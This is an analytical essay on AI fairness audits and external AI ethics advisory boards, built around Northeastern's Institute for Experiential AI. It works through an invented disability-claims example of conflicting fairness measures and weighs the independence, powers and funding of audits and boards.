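The client projects summarised in the Institute for Experiential AI's *Resources* include a bias audit of an insurance company's AI system, which predicted the resolution of long-term disability claims. The auditors interviewed stakeholders, analysed the data and tested the system for group and individual fairness across demographic and socio-economic factors. They then gave the insurer recommendations on reducing bias, continued monitoring and a governance framework for its data and AI.

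The institute doesn't name the insurer, date the project or report any results, so it isn't clear whether the model was biased or whether the audit took place while Baeza-Yates worked there.

Auditors assess group fairness by comparing a system's decisions or error rates between groups, such as women and men. Individual fairness means treating people alike if they are alike in the relevant respects. An auditor could test it by finding pairs of claimants with the same diagnosis, age and occupation and checking that they get similar scores, or by changing the postcode in a claimant's file and rerunning the model. Deciding what counts as relevant is harder. Income may help to predict recovery, because richer people can pay for more treatment, but a poor claimant could reasonably object to being scored differently for that reason.

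Testing for group fairness also requires data on who belongs to which group. Baeza-Yates sees a paradox here. He thinks categories such as race are arbitrary and would like to eliminate them, but without them nobody can measure the harm that biased data have done.

Some invented figures show how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose the auditors have 1,000 old claims from each of two groups. A claim resolves if the claimant recovers and returns to work, and the model flags the claims it rates as likely to resolve.

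| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that resolved | 600 | 400 |
| Claims the model flagged | 580 | 480 |
| Correct flags | 480 | 320 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 160 |
| Resolving claims the model missed | 120 | 80 |
| Share of resolving claims it found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 17% | 33% |

The model finds 80% of the resolving claims in both groups, so it passes one common fairness test. But its flags are wrong about twice as often for group B as for group A. Overall accuracy barely reflects this difference, at 78% for A and 76% for B.

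The auditors can't just ask the insurer to equalise everything between the groups. Fewer people in group B recover, so there are more people the model can flag wrongly. To cut the share of B's flags that are wrong to 17% while still finding 320 resolving claims, the model could make only about 67 wrong flags instead of 160. It would then wrongly flag 11% of the people in B who don't recover, compared with 25% in A, so it would have to judge B much more accurately than A.

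The insurer could instead require a higher score to flag anyone in B. But then it would miss more of the people in B who recover, and it would treat two claimants with the same score differently, which goes against individual fairness.

So the auditors have to know what the insurer does with a flag. If flagged claimants are offered help with returning to work, those who could return but aren't flagged lose out because they never hear from the adviser. The model misses 20% of the people who could return in each group, which seems fair. If flagged claimants face closer scrutiny and pressure to go back, the model harms those it wrongly flags while they are still too ill to work, who number 160 in B and 100 in A.

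The auditors can make the choice explicit by giving each error a cost. Let *w* be the harm of a wrong flag and *m* the harm of a miss. The total harm is 100*w* + 120*m* in group A and 160*w* + 80*m* in group B. Group B is worse off if

60*w* > 40*m*,

which means that a wrong flag is more than two-thirds as bad as a miss. If it is less bad than that, group A is worse off. The model and its errors are the same in both cases, and no statistic can tell the auditors which ratio is right.

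Canca said many companies bring the practice a model and ask whether it is fair. She told Northeastern University that definitions of fairness conflict, and that claiming to have optimised for fairness "means absolutely nothing" without a working definition. The institute's summary of the insurer's audit leaves out the definition of fairness the auditors used and what the insurer did with the predictions.

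Group averages can mislead too. In his July 2026 slides, Baeza-Yates notes that a model with 83% accuracy may be right every time on simple cases and only half the time on complex ones, if there are two simple cases for each complex one. In disability insurance, the complex cases may well be people with several illnesses. A model could make many errors on these people in both groups and still pass a comparison of group A with group B.

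### "Never audit an illegitimate system"

In his PyCon DE keynote, Baeza-Yates said that every audit should start by checking whether the system is legitimate. In the insurer's case, that means asking whether it should be predicting these recoveries at all. His rule for auditors was "Never audit an illegitimate system," because auditing one legitimises it. He said that this had happened but didn't give an example. In the ACM statement, he and Matthews similarly say that nobody should use transparency to legitimise a system or to pass responsibility to someone else.

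*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) makes the philosophical argument that legitimacy determines whether a system should have power over people at all, while fairness concerns only how it should use that power. Discussing fairness first therefore tacitly endorses the power of whoever runs the system. For example, an auditor might accurately report that a lie detector for benefit claimants is wrong equally often about men and women, and that report could still help to sell the lie detector.

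Companies have good reasons to want a report like that. According to ICLR Blogposts' *Fairness Audits as Theater*, hiring a reputable auditor gives a company evidence of due diligence if it is sued and lets it call its system fair. The audit also reassures employees and reduces outside pressure on the company to change.

The rule makes sense for an auditor paid by the system's owner, because the owner controls the report. It makes less sense for investigators working against the owner's wishes, who may have to audit a system to show that it is illegitimate. Scrutiny by Foxglove, a non-profit that takes legal action over technology, hardly lent legitimacy to two algorithms it challenged. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) reports that Foxglove helped to reverse the algorithm that England's exam regulator had used for A-level grades and to halt a Home Office algorithm for sorting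 visa applications.

In the insurer's case, the institute says the audit covered ethical risks, but it doesn't say whether the auditors first asked if the system was legitimate or whether they interviewed any claimants.

### The limits of paid audits

Birhane and colleagues reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with the work of law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaigners and governments. They found that only some audits led to accountability, such as a change to the product or a fine. They class an auditor as internal if it has a contract with the organisation it audits. By that definition, the institute was an internal auditor for the insurer, even though it belongs to a university.

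Baeza-Yates wants a third party to do the audit, and he sees a conflict of interest in self-assessment. But a paid auditor has a milder version of the same conflict, since it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh.

The same researchers looked at three consultancies that sell audits and concluded that the work was subordinate to the clients' needs. One of the three had set a precedent for policy, but otherwise the effects were unclear or unstated. This is fairly weak evidence against paid audits in general, because three firms are a small sample and the researchers relied largely on what the firms had published. Audits may also have real effects that go unstated, such as when a client quietly fixes its model after a confidential audit. But people outside the company would never find out about the fix, so the audit gives them no reason to trust the model more.

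Paid auditors have a large advantage in getting access to information. Birhane and colleagues note that auditors without a contract struggle to get the information they need and may face retaliation from the company. The institute's team could interview people about the insurer's model and analyse its data, access that a journalist would probably not have had. In return, the institute had to keep its clients' information confidential, as Baeza-Yates did with his own projects with companies.

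In the ACM principles, Baeza-Yates and Matthews want auditing strategies to be public so that researchers and public-interest groups can review them and recommend improvements. The institute could do this and keep its access by publishing which groups it compared in the insurer's model, which error it considered worse and how large a gap it would have accepted, without naming the client or releasing anyone's claim. Its summary does not include these details. The audit may have been excellent, but what the institute published about it falls short of a standard that its research director helped to write.

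The law requires some audits. New York's Local Law 144 requires annual audits of AI hiring tools, as Birhane and colleagues note. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires independent audits of how the largest platforms profile consumers, according to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*. But the EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, The National Law Review reported in July 2026.

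For many other systems, a company still decides whether to hire an auditor. The Responsible AI Practice remains open to companies that want one. Canca still directs it, according to the Institute for Experiential AI's *Our People*. In February 2026 she hosted a workshop on putting principles such as fairness and transparency into practice, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Practice*.

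## Asking an outside ethics board for advice

The Institute for Experiential AI launched its AI Ethics Advisory Board on 28 July 2022, with Baeza-Yates and Canca as co-chairs. The board is for companies that have one hard question about an AI system but don't need an audit or a new set of procedures.

The board had 44 members, according to TechTarget's *New AI ethics advisory board will deal with challenges*. A core group came from Northeastern's faculty, including the philosophers named in Northeastern University's *John Basl, Ronald Sandler, and Sina Fazelpour Named Experts*. Others worked at Carnegie Mellon, Harvard, MIT, the Mayo Clinic, the healthcare provider Kaiser Permanente and the industrial company Honeywell, according to Kelly's *AI Ethics Advisory Board Offers Guidance on How to Develop and Deploy*. The whole board planned to meet twice a year to discuss ethical questions about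 AI, while smaller teams dealt with clients.

### From request to recommendation

Any organisation, including a company or government body, can ask the board for advice. The two chairs may decline a request if they see a conflict of interest or have ethical concerns. If they accept it, the board forms a subcommittee of a few members with suitable expertise to consider the question and try to resolve it, according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern launches AI Ethics Advisory Board to help chart a responsible future*.

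Suppose a hospital wants advice on whether to use software that predicts which patients will miss appointments. It might consult a philosopher, a machine-learning researcher and someone like Tamiko Eto, a board member who managed research compliance at Kaiser Permanente. The hospital would pay a consulting fee for their time and receive recommendations.

A client could ignore the board's recommendations. Baeza-Yates told TechTarget that the board's main goal was to ask the right questions and get the right answers, "and then they're on ...". However, the board could publicise its recommendations if the technology was risky. The institute hasn't said publicly what it charges or how risky a technology must be for the board to do this.

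The chairs' right to refuse requests on ethical grounds has both a benefit and a drawback. Baeza-Yates said in 2024 that one reason for having the board was that organisations need to know whether specific AI applications are legitimate. If the chairs turn away the maker of a lie detector for benefit claimants, they avoid appearing to endorse the product, which fits his rule against auditing illegitimate systems. But the maker doesn't get a reasoned explanation of what is wrong with it. The chairs would do better to take the request and be willing to answer "don't build this", unless the client obviously only wants an endorsement.

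### The case for an outside board

Baeza-Yates gave three reasons for the board in the Institute for Experiential AI's 2024 article on its services: internal ethics boards have a conflict of interest, too few experts understand the issues, and organisations don't yet need this kind of advice all the time.

Members of an internal ethics board have a conflict of interest. In April 2023 the AI governance researchers Schuett, Reuel and Carlier pointed out in *How to design an AI ethics board* that these members are employees and that senior management can disband the board. This makes it harder for them to talk openly about risks when reducing those risks would cost the company money.

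Outside members don't make a board independent if the company still controls it. Google announced an external council of eight people on 26 March 2019 and ended it nine days later. Walker (2019) gave the company's explanation in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, which was that the council couldn't work as intended "in the current environment". One invitee had declined to join and Google's staff had petitioned against another, according to Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry*. Clients can't dissolve Northeastern's board, but they can stop asking it for advice.

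In *Ethics in AI*, his slides for a May 2021 talk, Baeza-Yates (2021) wrote that ethics boards should be compulsory when people may suffer, and that at least 50% of their members should come from outside. The board he went on to chair has no members from the client, but consulting it is voluntary.

His point about scarce experts is also sound. Schuett and colleagues note that an external board can work for several companies, which lets it build expertise and spread its costs. This matters most to smaller firms. Kashyap Kompella, an analyst at RPA2AI Research, told TechTarget that only large organisations tended to have ethics boards and that Northeastern's could "help democratize access" to expertise.

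Axon, which makes Tasers, paid each of the 11 members of its former ethics board $5,000 a year, plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. With two official meetings a year, that comes to $15,000 a member, or $165,000 for the whole board, before travel. A firm with one question a year would get poor value from a standing board like this. How much it would save by going to Northeastern instead depends on Northeastern's fee, which isn't public.

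The claim that companies need advice only occasionally is more doubtful. Alan Pelz-Sharpe, founder of the research firm Deep Analysis, gave it some support when he told TechTarget that software for reading numbers off a form doesn't need an audit. The need arises when AI makes decisions about someone's finances, health or freedom, and many firms have few systems of that kind. But somebody inside the company has to recognise an ethical question and decide to send it to the board, and that person has the conflict of interest that an outside board is supposed to avoid.

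A company can bypass even a standing ethics board. In 2022, Axon announced plans to develop Taser-equipped drones for schools without consulting its board first, and nine of the 11 members resigned. A board that meets a company only on request is even easier to bypass, and its experts can't threaten to resign because they hold no position at the client.

Nigel Duffy, a former AI executive at the accounting firm EY, doubted that some companies would consult the board. He told TechTarget that whether a system is biased against a sex or a race is a sensitive question, which many organisations might want to keep in-house. The board's freedom to publicise its advice probably makes companies more reluctant. Those with dangerous products have more to fear from publicity, so the board would tend to see the safer cases. It could reduce this problem by agreeing with each client in advance when it would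 publish, perhaps only if the client went ahead against its advice and put people at risk of serious harm.

### Advice without a veto

TechTarget compared the board to an institutional review board, the kind of committee that American hospitals and universities use to review research on people. But Canca told Northeastern University, "This is not a review board or a compliance board," and said the aim was to work out the ethical issues and create better technology.

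She was right about the powers of an institutional review board, which has to approve a study before researchers can collect any data, as Bernstein, Levi and colleagues explain in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021). But its scope is narrower, because under federal rules it should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the research findings. Northeastern's board can consider what a product would do to society, but can't stop anyone from selling it.

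Kompella thought a board needs more power than this. To be effective, he said, it must be able to change "the what and how" of a product's design, development and deployment if the product breaches responsible AI principles. Schuett and colleagues agree that boards are probably more effective if their decisions are binding. They add that a contract with the company, backed by financial penalties, can give an external board this power, so Northeastern could in principle have offered such a contract.

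A board with a veto might have attracted few companies, and without clients it couldn't have made any product safer. Schuett and colleagues expect many companies to oppose such a powerful board. In 2023 they knew of only one that could make binding decisions, Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram. Companies probably wouldn't have bought more than a recommendation from a university selling advice by the case.

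Kompella's objection carries more weight for the largest developers. Frimpong (2026), in *Ethics Suppression in AI Development*, compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that competition can weaken ethical oversight even when the committees and policies stay in place. One way this happens is that ethics teams only advise and can't change a decision to release a product. Frimpong relied on governance documents, public statements and reports, which reveal only part of how the companies made their decisions, and all four were under heavy competitive pressure. The study therefore can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of how the companies designed their oversight.

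An ethics board's advice can influence a company even if the board has no veto. The technology analyst Enderle (2022), in *The Critical Nature of the AI Ethics Advisory Board*, argued that a company that follows an independent board's recommendations can better defend itself against a charge of causing harm on purpose, which typically brings much larger penalties. Ignoring the recommendations would probably weaken its defense, since there would be a written record of the warning. That risk encourages companies to follow the advice they receive, but it could also make a nervous legal department reluctant to consult a board.

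Researchers who apply to one of Stanford University's large AI funding programmes have to describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. A panel of academics from fields such as philosophy, medicine and computer science responds, sometimes over several rounds. Projects are rarely rejected, but the programme releases the money only when this process is complete, so researchers cannot easily avoid the advice.

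The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. These are the researchers' own impressions, and some may have been reluctant to criticise a process that controls their funding. Still, Bernstein and colleagues describe a panel about as collaborative as Canca wanted hers to be, and applicants can't skip it.

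A company could copy this by holding back a project's budget until the team has replied in writing to the outside board's advice, with reasons for any disagreement. It could also pair the outside board with an internal committee, as the software company SAP does, according to *SCOR* (2025). The internal committee could have the power to stop a release, while the outside board gave advice unaffected by anyone's bonus.

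### The fee, the facts and the people affected

A client's fee also makes the board depend on the client. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company that funds a board directly can use the money to get decisions it likes, and they prefer indirect funding. Meta, for example, pays for its Oversight Board through a trust that it funds several years in advance.

The pressure on Northeastern's experts was probably milder, because they had other jobs and no single client's fee would have mattered much to them. The institute had more at stake, because it hoped to sell the same clients the other services of Canca's consulting team. A co-chair who screens requests for conflicts of interest shouldn't also have a reason to want the business. The institute could have given the screening to a member from outside Northeastern.

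An outside board relies on the client for most of its facts as well as for money. Schuett and colleagues point out that a company may withhold information, delay it or bury it in long documents. They recommend that boards cross-check several sources and build good relationships with a few trusted employees. A team formed for one request has little time for that. Duffy also said that the people who use AI in a business and the people in charge of compliance often lack the skills to talk to each other, so the team may hear two different accounts of the same product.

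TechTarget described the board as "essentially an academic group", although some of its members come from companies. That alone is a weak objection, since a tenured philosopher can probably risk offending a client more easily than a consultant can. The more serious gap concerns the people affected by AI systems. Duffy thought that providing a connection to these communities could be a very important role for the board.

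Two of the board's members, Basl and Sandler, had made a similar point. They wrote an earlier report on ethics committees with the consultancy Accenture, and Basl said the experts a committee needs include "members of an affected community", according to Northeastern University's *Northeastern researchers team up with Accenture to offer a road map*. When Baeza-Yates described the new board's diversity, he mentioned gender, geography and type of industry.

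The difference could affect the advice. A panel of experts might have noticed that the Dutch childcare risk model used nationality as a factor, but a parent would have known how officials treated people who made small mistakes on a form. A subcommittee could learn this by interviewing parents, but the institute hasn't said whether its teams do anything similar.

### A financial firm's own board

The Institute for Experiential AI has also helped a client plan an external ethics board. The institute lists a six-month engagement with a financial services firm among its past projects, but doesn't name the firm or date the work. Its experts met regularly with the firm's executives and advised on ethical risk assessment, data governance, bias and explainability. They also helped design "a scalable framework for an external Ethics Advisory Board". The institute doesn't say whether the firm appointed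 anyone to the board.

A firm that makes many decisions about credit or fraud has good reasons to want its own board, because the members would get to know its systems and wouldn't have to start afresh with each question. But the firm would probably choose and pay those members, and it could dissolve the board, as Google did, or bypass it, as Axon did. Schuett and colleagues suggest that the board should choose its own new members after the first appointments, and that the company shouldn't be able to remove members because of their decisions.

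### The board since its launch

It is hard to tell how much organisations have used Northeastern's board. Searches turn up no published recommendations, no count of the requests it has handled and no named successor to Baeza-Yates as co-chair. It isn't clear whether he gave up that role when he left the institute.

The lack of published advice may have an innocent explanation, such as confidentiality or a run of low-risk cases. But the institute could publish the number of requests without identifying clients, and Axon's former board issued two annual reports even though it advised only one company. The lack of published advice also works against one of the board's original aims. TechTarget reported that its members hoped governments would base laws on some of its work.

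The institute was still advertising the board in 2026 on its page Northeastern University's *AI Ethics Advisory Board*. There it argues that an in-house ethics team can be costly and hard to build, and offers "conflict-free ethical guidance" from more than 40 experts. "Conflict-free" is too strong if clients still pay the experts for their time. The page doesn't name the chairs, give a price or describe any cases.

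Companies can now also send questions about ethics and governance to a general service, the Institute for Experiential AI's *Ask an AI Expert*. Staff review each question and may send an answer, share a resource or suggest a conversation with the right person. The institute doesn't mention the board when describing this service, so it isn't clear which questions the board would still receive.
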